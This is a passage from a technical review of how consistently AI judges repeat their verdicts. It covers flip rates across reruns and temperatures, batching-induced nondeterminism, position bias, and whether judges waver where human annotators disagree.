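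The two judges were inconsistent on mostly different questions. Each had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 questions, but only two questions were in both sets, which is about what we would expect by chance. One maths question had a flip rate of 46% with GPT-4o-mini and zero with GPT-4.1-mini. Across all 29 questions, the correlation between the judges' flip rates was only about 0.1, so a question that is hard for one judge to settle may be easy for another, though the sample is small and the true correlation could be much higher.

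These flip rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use, where one answer is often clearly better. Yagubyan chose answers that were close in quality, and both sets averaged more than 9 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately.

The study also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. A judge that always picks the first answer would then choose each answer about half the time, producing a flip rate near 50% without any randomness in the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Yagubyan finds that answer A won most of the runs on 21 of the 29 questions, and interprets this as a bias towards the first answer. But the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, so a preference for its own answers could produce the same result. The 13.6% therefore mixes sampling randomness with position bias, and we can't separate them using the published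 figures.

### Larger studies and newer judges

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three judges with downloadable weights three times each at a temperature of 0.6. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times on 61.3% of 761 MT-Bench comparisons. On each of the other comparisons, at least one of the three verdicts differed from the rest, so its flip rate was at least 13%.

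The main measure here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two sets of verdicts. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers often ask for at least 0.8. On MT-Bench, Qwen3-32B scored 0.56, a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.27. All three scored higher when they only had to say whether a summary was consistent with a news article, at 0.79, 0.63 and 0.33 respectively.

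Norman and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, all at a temperature of zero. To test consistency, they asked 17 of the judges the same questions three to five times, with caching turned off so that no judge could return a stored answer. The rates at which runs matched the majority verdict imply a mean flip rate of 3.1% on MT-Bench and 5.0% on JudgeBench, even though JudgeBench's questions have objectively correct answers.

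Among the models released in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a flip rate of 1.1% on both tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had 2.1% on MT-Bench and 1.4% on JudgeBench, and GPT-5.4 had 3.5% and 3.4%. GLM-5 was much less steady on JudgeBench (8.1%) than on MT-Bench (3.4%). Newer judges were not always steadier. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from 2025, had the lowest rate on MT-Bench (0.5%), while MiniMax M2.7, from March 2026, had one of the two highest (5.7%). Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the rates might differ in normal use.

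*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports lower rates for some models of the same generation. When asked again about 1,152 items, GPT-5.5 changed 7 scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 8 and Claude Opus 4.5 changed 12 (0.6% to 1.0%). Gemma 4, run at temperature zero, changed none. The service that ran the other three models set their temperature and did not disclose it. The researchers had also changed the form of the request after collecting most of the original replies, which may have caused some of the score changes.

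Ayyagari ran each judge ten times at temperature zero on 5,000 comparisons from Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from real users' requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts in 4.9% of pairs of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 5.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.6%. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 9.7%. Position bias can't explain these changes, because Ayyagari kept the answers in the same order in every run.

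Ayyagari had Gemini judge each Arena-Hard comparison ten times at temperature zero, and its verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of them. Half of those inconsistent comparisons split 7–3 or closer, and only 26% had a single dissenting verdict, so most showed more than an occasional slip.

### What lowering the temperature changes

When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons ten times at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini's mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. Using fewer runs accounts for a little of this drop, because it lowers the measured flip rate. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven questions, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them. Yagubyan suspects that the system serving the model causes these changes. But if the order of the answers was still being shuffled, a judge that always picked the first answer would also have a flip rate of about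 50%.

Scores also vary less at lower temperatures. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of its scores for the same reply was 1.01 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at zero. Even at 0.5 the median was zero, so at least half of the replies got the same score all five times, and the average came from a minority whose scores varied a good deal.

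Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much of the variation comes from temperature. Twelve judges graded 2,377 student essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7. On the Portuguese essays, marked out of 1,000, a judge's repeated grades for the same essay had a typical standard deviation of about 43 points. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges grade some essays at temperature zero. This removed 38–100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge, and 44–61% for the mid-priced and premium models. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, those models still had roughly 60–75% of their original standard deviation.

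The effect of lowering the temperature seems to depend on the model family. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, asked five models to score answers from a company's chatbot ten times at temperatures of 0 and 1. Lowering the temperature removed nearly all the variation from Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and clearly reduced it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku's completeness scores became slightly more variable.

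Yet the same Haiku model gave different verdicts in only 0.13% of pairs of runs in Ayyagari's main experiment. In Ayyagari's smaller pilot the figure was 2.9%, and Norman and colleagues' results imply a flip rate of 3.9% on MT-Bench and 5.6% on JudgeBench, all at temperature zero. The pilot asked for the verdict as free text, while the main experiment made the judge fill in a form. The comparisons may also have been easier in the main experiment, which set newer models' answers against those of an old version of GPT-4. Ayyagari left caching on, so stored answers may have hidden some changes. These results suggest that steadiness depends heavily on the task and the set-up too, though Ayyagari treats it as a property of the judge.

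Haldar and Hockenmaier present weak evidence for their conclusion that switching off sampling makes judges less accurate. In the test on summaries, accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below the average for a single sampled run, which is within the normal variation between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three sampled runs raised accuracy more, by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

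### Why verdicts still change at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model makes no random draw, so the same input should always give the same output. The usual explanation for why this doesn't happen starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

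A language model adds a huge number of values to compute the score of a single token. Providers save money by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the software may group the additions differently depending on the batch's size, so the rounding depends on how busy the server is. Zhu and Zhang (2026) regard this mechanism as settled in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* and cite a 2025 account of it by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Ayyagari lists other possible causes. Some models send each token through only part of their network, and which part can depend on other people's requests. A provider may also run the same model on different hardware.

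These rounding differences are tiny, so the same token usually still has the highest score. Suppose the verdicts "A" and "B" have scores of 20.405 and 20.000, which would be a 60–40 split at a temperature of 1. A rounding difference of 0.002 will not change the verdict, but it can if the scores are 20.001 and 20.000.

Few verdicts are likely to be that close to a tie, but a judge that writes an explanation first has many more chances to diverge. If rounding can change one word in 500, a 300-word explanation has a 45% chance of containing at least one such word (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰). If rounding does change a word, the model continues from different text and may reach a different verdict. This could be why Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote an explanation first, changed its verdict on one comparison in eight.

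Decision models, which return a probability for each option, make near-ties easier to see. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one of them, Jev, judged five times whether answers met a set of criteria. Under the two main ways of asking, about 3% of its verdicts on chemistry answers changed at least once. Every change was on an item where the average probability that the answer met the criterion was between 0.4 and 0.6. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), five decision models each judged 50 JudgeBench comparisons twice. Four models repeated every choice and the fifth repeated 96%. One model returned the same probabilities both times. For the others, the average change in probability ranged from 0.007 to 0.039, and the largest single change was 0.11. Changes this small can flip a verdict only when the probability is already near one half.

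Zhu and Zhang's study shows that small changes in a judge's scores can reorder its rankings when nearly all the candidates are close to tied. They tested whether a judge could tell from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem if the final answer would be right. They preregistered their tests, fixing the pass marks before collecting data. In the first test, the judge ran at temperature zero and estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct. When they repeated the requests, these probabilities typically changed by only 0.007, but the median correlation between the first and second rankings of the four solutions was 0.40, far below the 0.90 they required.

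The rankings changed because there was almost no difference between the solutions being ranked. In 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong. The smallest gap between two probabilities in a group was typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so any tiny disturbance could swap the order of those two solutions.

In the second test, a judge ranked ten candidates. At least a day later, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 of these requests again, identical down to the last byte, and got the same ranking 78 times. The delay was not to blame, since the rate was about 80% both for repeats on the same day and for repeats on different days. Changing provider didn't solve the problem either. Median agreement at four providers ranged from 74% to 88%. (The study's 52,988 requests are the total number sent over the whole project, and most of its results rest on far fewer cases.)

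Engineers have written software that performs the additions in the same order whatever the batch size, which makes the results identical again but is somewhat slower. Zhu and Zhang tried such software on their own server, and it reduced disagreement when the server was handling few requests. When they sent many requests at once, disagreement rose 8.4-fold, back to about the level of the commercial services. So the software doesn't yet guarantee repeatable verdicts under a normal workload, at least in the configuration they used.

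### Reruns, order swaps and rewording

Many studies call a verdict unstable if it changes when researchers swap the order of the answers or reword the instructions. Some of those verdicts would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. Norman and colleagues repeated the same JudgeBench questions with the answers in the original order and in reverse order, so their data allow a rough comparison.

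| Judge | Pairs of identical runs that differ | Verdicts that change when the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| GLM-5 | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.1% | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 judges | 8.7% | 17.3% |

(The middle column is one minus their test–retest figure. They describe that figure as Krippendorff's alpha, but it fits their other results only if it is the plain share of matching runs.)

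For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, reversing the order changed no more verdicts than asking again. Qwen 3 8B almost never changed its verdict on an identical question but changed more than a third when the order was reversed. If a study shuffled the order between runs, Qwen would look like one of the most random judges in the table, although it is one of the most repeatable. The comparison is only approximate because Norman and colleagues may have compared majority verdicts for the two orders, which would have cancelled out some of the random changes in the right-hand column.

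*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) first measures how often each judge disagrees with itself on identical reruns, then reports only the changes above that baseline. Using six reruns instead of three changed the estimated baseline by at most 0.4 percentage points.

Yagubyan's test of wording has no such baseline. Each judge compared ten pairs of answers 20 times under each of two sets of instructions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Chance could account for some of these changes. If a judge's verdicts on a question split 55–45 in the long run, two batches of 20 runs with the same instructions would have different majorities about four times in ten, ignoring ties. One set of instructions also told the judge to think step by step, so the test changed the method as well as the wording.

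A judge's verdict can even depend on how the answers are labeled. In an early version of Zhu and Zhang's first test, the judge answered "A" or "B" to say whether a solution was correct. Switching the meanings of the two letters tended to reverse the ranking of the solutions, with a median correlation of −0.63 between the two versions. Repeating the request unchanged had a much smaller effect.

The form of the verdict also affects how inconsistent a judge appears. In Zhu and Zhang's 100 repeated rankings, the complete order matched 78% of the time, but the first-place candidate matched 95% of the time. Each ranking contains 45 pairs of candidates, and 98.6% of the pairs were in the same order. A complete ranking fails to match if even two neighbours swap places, so the rate at which rankings change can't be compared with the rate for a judge choosing between two answers.

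Identical requests can also reach different model versions, because providers sometimes update the model behind a name. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average essay grade shifted in all five. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, it fell by 133 points out of 1,000, about three times the typical standard deviation of repeated grades. If a provider made such a switch partway through an experiment, researchers might mistake the change in grades for inconsistency in a single judge.

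## Are AI judges less consistent where people disagree?

AI judges are only slightly less consistent on questions where people disagree. In a comparison covering 2,000 short texts, the spread of four models' answers correlated only weakly (0.20 to 0.24) with the spread among human annotators. On some dilemmas that split people roughly two to one, most AI judges give the same answer nearly every time.

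### Reddit quarrels

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each model three times on each of 2,939 unedited Reddit stories, at a temperature of 0.4. GPT-4.1 returned the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on about 94%, Qwen2.5 72B on about 90% and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%. If the remaining stories all split 2–1, the mean flip rates were between 1.3% and 4.5%. So moral disputes did not make these judges especially inconsistent. By comparison, Haldar and Hockenmaier's most consistent judge, which picked the better of two chatbot answers, gave three matching verdicts only 61% of the time, though it was a different model at a slightly higher temperature.

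The models agreed with each other much less than with themselves. Any two of them gave the same verdict on only 63% to 77% of the stories. Most of that disagreement must come from consistent differences between the models, because each model rarely changed its verdict.

To see which stories caused trouble, the researchers drew 15 verdicts on each of 200 stories and computed the entropy as a share of its maximum. The averages ran from 0.04 for GPT-4.1 to 0.16 for DeepSeek V3, all below the 0.20 of a 9–1 split. They then checked whether a model's entropy on a story predicted how often its verdict changed when they edited the story. They took the entropy from runs 2 to 15 and used run 1 as the verdict to compare against. Otherwise an odd first verdict would have raised both numbers at once and created a correlation by itself. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek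 V3. (The paper's abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71, perhaps from an analysis without this precaution.)

A model that gives inconsistent verdicts on a story is therefore also easier to sway on it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe such stories as morally ambiguous, but they inferred the ambiguity from the models' verdicts, not from the votes on Reddit. A model that is close to a tie between verdicts will be inconsistent and easy to sway whatever the reason for the near-tie, so these correlations don't show whether people disagree about the same stories.

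"No one at fault" verdicts changed most often after a story was edited, in 54.0% of cases, compared with 50.6% for "everyone at fault", 29.8% for "narrator at fault" and 8.9% for "other person at fault". (Elsewhere the paper gives 30.2% for "no one at fault".) It is plausible that no-fault verdicts change most, since one detail that makes either party look slightly worse can change the verdict. But these figures compare verdicts before and after an edit, so they do not measure self-consistency.

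Rare verdicts also look less stable for a purely statistical reason. "Other person at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, and most changed verdicts moved towards it. Suppose a judge usually returns "other person" on 900 stories and "no one" on 100, and departs from its usual verdict in 5% of runs on every story. If we take one run as the reference, 34% of its "no one" verdicts will change on the next run, but only 5.5% of its "other person" verdicts will, because about a third of the "no one" verdicts were departures from the judge's usual verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the majority of three runs as their reference, which would reduce these figures to about 11% and 5%, so the effect is too small to explain the gap they found.

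Some evidence suggests that different models find the same stories hard. The researchers also tested reasoning models, which write out their deliberations before answering, and looked for passages where a model rechecked its conclusion. Such passages appeared in 45.8% of the deliberations overall, but when one model rechecked itself on a story, the others did so 85.2% of the time. When the models rechecked themselves under all three prompt formats, the verdict was the same in every format only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. This overlap between models differs from Yagubyan's finding that two OpenAI judges were inconsistent on mostly different questions, although Yagubyan measured changes between identical runs rather than between prompt formats.

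### Dilemmas written to be ambiguous

Researchers can also write ambiguity into the questions. In 2023 Scherrer and colleagues surveyed language models with moral scenarios of low and high ambiguity. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reports that the early research found models mirrored human preferences when ambiguity was low but were often uncertain when it was high. In one ambiguous scenario, the choice is whether to kill a gang's leader, which is the only way to save the gang's hostages.

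This looks like the human pattern, but it has weakened in newer models. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on 302 of the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios. They collected 60 answers per scenario at a temperature of 1, with ten repeats for each combination of three wordings and two option orders. For 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of breaking the moral rule was below 50%. For most developers, newer models were less likely than older ones to break the rule on the same ambiguous dilemmas, often with a probability below 25%.

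In this design, a judge can score near 50% without contradicting itself. The researchers swapped the order of the options, so a model that always picks the first one would score 50%. This kind of order bias may explain some of the uncertainty in the 2023 survey, which used the same method. But if a model breaks the rule in only 10% of the 60 answers, its average flip rate on identical prompts can't be above 10%. Many newer models must therefore be fairly self-consistent on dilemmas written to be hard.

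Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. They sorted each scenario by whether people mostly broke the rule, mostly kept it or were close to evenly split, and did the same for each model. GPT-4o-mini matched people's class most often, on 65% of the scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it on 50%. These figures measure agreement with people, not whether the models answered inconsistently on the scenarios that split the survey.

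### Comparing the two spreads

A better test measures the spread of human labels and of a model's labels on the same items. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, using 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment with one or more of 28 emotion categories. Four models then each labelled every comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. The researchers measured the spread of the human labels and of each model's labels for each comment by computing their entropy.

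The correlation between the two was 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.23 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.24 for Qwen3-8B. The link is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too weak to predict human disagreement on any particular comment. An older and much smaller model, RoBERTa, reached 0.47 after training on labels from the same dataset.

A handful of annotators gives only a rough measure of how much people disagree, which lowers the correlation. Suppose the wider population splits 90–10 on half the texts and 60–40 on the other half. Three annotators will disagree on about 27% of the first group and 72% of the second. Even a model that identified every text's group correctly would have a correlation of only 0.45 with the observed disagreement. The highest achievable correlation for these comments is unknown, but it is at least 0.47, which RoBERTa reached, so rough measurement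 can't fully explain why the other models did so much worse.

The choice of comments probably had the opposite effect, raising the correlation, because correlations are usually higher when a sample includes more extreme cases. Inoshita and colleagues took a quarter of their sample from comments on which no two annotators chose the same label, although these made up only 6.3% of the dataset. They also included more comments with complete agreement than an ordinary sample would contain.

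The models' entropy is also an imperfect measure of changing answers, because a reply could list several emotions. A model that answers "anger and disgust" ten times out of ten has an entropy of one bit without ever changing its answer. For GPT-5.4-mini, the correlation between entropy and human disagreement was 0.22 at temperature zero and 0.21 at temperature 1, which suggests that it came mostly from such lists. For Qwen3-8B, the correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.21, so variation from sampling did contribute. The true correlation between human disagreement and changed answers could be lower than the published figures for all four models.

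### Knowing about disagreement without showing it

Models may know more about human disagreement than their repeated answers reveal. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared two ways of finding out. They either asked a model what share of annotators would say yes, or asked it ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers. They then compared the predicted variance with the variance among real annotators:

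variance = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share who say yes. The variance is 0.09 for a 90–10 split and 0.24 for a 60–40 split. It is the same whichever answer the majority gives, so a model that predicts 40–60 where people split 60–40 still gets a perfect score.

In 95% of 120 comparisons, the stated shares tracked human variance better than the repeated answers did. If a model predicts that 60% of annotators will call a post hateful, "hateful" is the most likely label, so the best strategy is to give that answer all ten times. A judge can therefore predict that people will disagree and still give the same verdict every time.

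Even the stated shares tracked disagreement only modestly. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual variance on random samples of about 1,000 items. The first three columns average over models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, and the last is for DeBERTa, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on the human splits. Developers rewarded the "reasoning-trained" models for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

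| Question | Ordinary models, direct answer | Ordinary models, step by step | Reasoning-trained models | Small model trained on human splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this post hate speech? | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Does it express a negative emotion? | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Does it express a positive emotion? | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Does it express an ambiguous emotion? | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
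| Which chatbot answer is more helpful? | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The last row is closest to what AI judges usually do, and its correlations are among the lowest. Training on thousands of examples of how people split did not help, which suggests that the text contains little information about which comparisons people will disagree on. The larger models did slightly better without this training, so the text must contain some.

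Training on checkable answers seems to make models worse at describing strong disagreement. Ni and colleagues also tested items on which at least two annotators dissented and the minority made up between a third and a half. On these items, reasoning-trained models estimated the split among annotators less accurately than ordinary models in 82% of comparisons. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step usually made its estimates more accurate, so writing out the reasoning was probably not the cause. In a sample of answers the researchers read, the reasoning-trained models mostly assumed annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way, whereas the ordinary models considered how people's backgrounds might differ.

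### Judges that hardly vary where people do

Some of the strongest evidence against a general link comes from a medical dilemma. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models which of two patients should get a donated kidney. The patients were alike except that Patient B had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs, which can damage the kidneys. The models could answer Patient A, Patient B or "decide randomly". In an earlier study with people, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B and the rest preferred to leave it to chance.

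Seven of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 configurations in total. Each configuration answered ten times per condition in separate sessions. Most chose "decide randomly" nearly every time, which is a consistent verdict in favour of a lottery rather than random variation in the judge. The reasoning configurations chose Patient A 9.4% of the time and the others 24.7%. Llama 4 Scout was just as consistent, but it chose Patient A almost every time and never the lottery. GPT-5.4-mini varied more, choosing Patient B about 20% of the time.

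The flip rate across people on this question is 32%, yet most of the judges had flip rates close to zero. The models' written reasoning suggests why. Models that held Patient B responsible but still chose the lottery usually acknowledged the responsibility, then set it aside on grounds of fairness. Hosseini and colleagues think alignment training probably encourages such answers but does not fully explain them. A model with a firm principle for a class of cases will judge them consistently, however much people disagree about the principle.

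Models are also uniform in how they justify moral choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning to classify more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. The two highest stages, which appeal to abstract principles, accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with roughly 20% among human adults. Each model's style of reasoning barely changed from one dilemma to the next. But a judge could appeal to human dignity in every answer and still change its verdict on the trolley problem when asked again. Some models paired high-stage arguments with choices more typical of lower stages.

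This kind of mismatch is different from a judge's failure to repeat its own verdicts, though researchers sometimes call both "inconsistency". *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska et al., 2026) compared 35 physicians and psychologists with seven models on disability assessments. In both groups, ratings of how well a patient functioned were not significantly related to decisions about whether the patient qualified for support. A judge could give the same rating and the same decision every time and still show this mismatch.

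### Disagreement and predictability can come apart

Brehmer's effect concerns outcomes that the available cues can't predict, and human disagreement is a poor guide to which outcomes those are. For instance, forecasters may all say "rain" when it is only 70% likely. People can also do badly on a question even when the cues predict the answer well.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives examples of predictable questions that language models get wrong. The study applies the lens model to six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers based on word patterns separated the two kinds of text well, so the texts contained usable cues. Probes, which are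 simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, could separate them too. The models' own answers did not separate them, and the models often rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts.

Laubrock therefore divides the judge's side of the lens in two. The model first encodes the cues internally and then reads that information out into an answer. Post-training mainly changed the second step. Sensitivity, a measure of how well the answers separate the two kinds of text, fell by 0.34 on average:

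d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts that probability into standard deviations. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 50% and a d′ of zero. If its d′ fell by 0.34, its AUC would drop to about 41%, which is worse than guessing. Post-training had the opposite effect on another task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true, where it improved poor answers.

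Inconsistent verdicts therefore don't show that a question is unpredictable, because the judge may fail to use what it has encoded. Nor do consistent verdicts show that a question is easy. In Laubrock's pilot work, four commercial models, including the two that had written the AI messages, called at most 16% of those messages AI-written. Their long-run flip rate would therefore average no more than about 16%, even though they were wrong about most of them. People in a separate experiment told the same messages apart fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82.

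Difficulty can also make a judge waver when there is nothing to disagree about, as Norman and colleagues' results on JudgeBench suggest.

### When the odds are known

Laubrock also changed how predictable the answer was without changing the texts, by telling the models that either 20% or 80% of them came from an AI. A judge that used this information perfectly would shift its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a text is AI-written) by the same amount for every text:

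ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) − ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models shifted by less than this, and most of the post-trained models shifted by more. Suppose two judges get no information from the text. Both are told that 80% of the texts are AI-written. One uses this share correctly and gives "AI" a probability of 80%. The other shifts its log-odds twice as far as it should, which gives 94%. If we sample their verdicts at a temperature of 1, the first judge will return "human" 20% of the time and the second only 6%. The second looks more consistent even though the question is equally uncertain for both.

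Post-training can therefore weaken the link between a question's uncertainty and how much a judge's verdicts vary. Laubrock read the models' probabilities directly and did not ask each question many times, so applying this example to repeated verdicts is an inference.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) links Brehmer's work to AI judges, citing it for the claim that people's consistency depends on how predictable the task is. The paper notes that language models are often more consistent than people, and suggests this is because the models weigh the cues more stably. The researchers replaced one human annotator at a time with a language model and checked whether agreement within the group changed, which does not test these claims. For film ratings, the model was statistically equivalent to a person (p = 0.004). For judgments of political claims, they could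 not show equivalence (p = 0.155), but this does not mean they found a difference.

Neither result measures how often the model would repeat its own answer. A direct counterpart to Brehmer's experiments would be to ask a judge the same forecasting questions many times while varying only how predictable the outcomes were.

### Other reasons contested questions might be unsteady

Even a strong link between human disagreement and inconsistent verdicts might not be due to noisy training labels, because the options in contested questions are often close. If two chatbot answers are about equally good, people will split, and a judge's scores for the two verdicts will be nearly equal, even if none of its training labels were wrong. But people can also split 60–40 because two camps each find a different answer obvious. Noisy labels could make a judge waver in both situations, while closeness alone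 should do so only in the first. To tell the two situations apart, researchers would have to ask people how sure they are as well as which answer they prefer.

Judges are also less consistent when they have more verdicts to choose from. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models changed their verdicts on unedited stories 78 times, but 55% of those changes, such as those between "narrator at fault" and "everyone at fault", didn't affect whether the narrator was to blame. More than half of the inconsistency would have disappeared if the only two verdicts had been that the narrator was to blame or wasn't.

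Hosseini and colleagues found a similar contrast. Their models were nearly unanimous when choosing among three ways to allocate the kidney. On the rating questions, which had five or seven possible answers, a typical model gave its most common rating only 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the question, which is a flip rate of 16% to 37%. Yet on one of those questions, whether Patient B was responsible for the harmful behaviour, people and models had almost the same average rating (4.42 and 4.43 out of 5). If we compared a contested question that has seven possible answers with a factual one that has two, we might mistake an effect of the number of answers for an effect of controversy.

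Longer and more complicated texts may increase both kinds of variation. In research cited by He and colleagues, people judged less consistently when they had more cues to consider. Inoshita and colleagues describe a study by Falk and Lapesa in which complex texts made both human annotators and trained models more uncertain about moral labels. The judge may also write a longer explanation for a long story, which gives two runs more chances to diverge. A fair comparison would match contested and uncontested stories for length.

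Missing context is one of the things that make a question unpredictable, so it is harder to dismiss as a nuisance. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models the unedited stories without asking for a verdict, 21% of the replies offered advice or a summary and blamed no one in particular. When given a fixed list of verdicts, the models almost never withheld judgment, even though the list included "not enough information". A judge that has to choose may fill in the missing facts differently each time.

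Small additions to a story can change a verdict a lot. In the kidney study, models without extended reasoning chose Patient A 37.4% of the time when Patient B had known the risks, but 12.6% when Patient B had no easy way of learning about them. If the story left this out, the judge would have to guess. In Sauter and Schirmer's scenarios, details such as making the hostages the decision-maker's own family typically raised the models' probability of breaking the rule by 5 to 15 percentage points. People's answers shifted by 8 to 12 points on average, depending on the kind of detail. Adding the missing facts and asking again would show how much of the inconsistency came from leaving them out.

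The way researchers pick contested questions can also distort the comparison. Suppose again that equal numbers of texts split the population 90–10 and 60–40, and that a judge's flip rate is 10% on the 90–10 texts and 40% on the 60–40 texts. If we call a text contested whenever three annotators aren't unanimous, about 27% of the contested group will be 90–10 texts, and about 28% of the uncontested group will be 60–40 texts. The judge's measured flip rates will then be about 32% on contested texts and 18% on uncontested ones, so the measured gap will be less than half the true one.

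He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found a related problem in studies of how well AI judges agree with people. Researchers had picked out the most disputed items because the human raters' scores diverged, which guaranteed that those raters would agree poorly. On these items, AI judges seemed to outperform the human raters in software tasks such as rating code summaries. A held-out human rater put in the AI judge's place showed the same apparent advantage on code summaries. For a set of commit messages (developers' notes on what they changed in a program) with six raters each, the team used three raters to find the contested items and the other three to measure human agreement. The same split would work for self-consistency. One group of people would identify the contested questions, and a second would confirm how much people disagree on them before anyone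 counts how often the judge changes its verdict.

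## How do noisy training answers and sampling temperature produce changing verdicts?

A language model learns from text by assigning probabilities to what comes next. If similar questions had different answers in that text, its best prediction divides the probability among those answers. A judge that samples its verdicts from these probabilities will sometimes give different verdicts on the same question. If this account is right, noisier training answers should produce less consistent judges. The mathematics holds for a model trained only to predict text, but later training can concentrate the probability on fewer answers, and experiments have tested only parts of the account.

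### Why training favours a spread

Suppose a model's training text contains many stories like the tea story. The verdict is "wrong" after 60% of them and "not wrong" after 40%, and nothing in the stories reveals which will follow. For each verdict, the model incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to that verdict. The average penalty is called the cross-entropy loss. If the model assigns a probability q to "wrong", its loss on these stories is:

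loss = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.6 ÷ q = 0.4 ÷ (1 − q), so q = 0.6. The loss is 0.67 there, 0.98 at q = 0.9 and 1.85 at q = 0.99, because a confident prediction adds a large loss when it is wrong.

Cross-entropy rewards a model for matching how often each verdict appears in its training answers, even though always giving the likelier verdict would be right most often. Training therefore rewards the model for reproducing the noise in those answers, whereas Harvey's forecasters made their forecasts worse by reproducing the noise in a series.

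The same spread can arise without any noise in the labels. Suppose a detail in each story fully determines the verdict, but the model hasn't learned to use that detail. It still can't tell the two groups of stories apart, so it still does best by assigning 0.6. A wide spread may therefore mean that the answers were noisy or that the model has more to learn. (A model that memorises the verdict on each story can escape the spread altogether, at least for those stories.)

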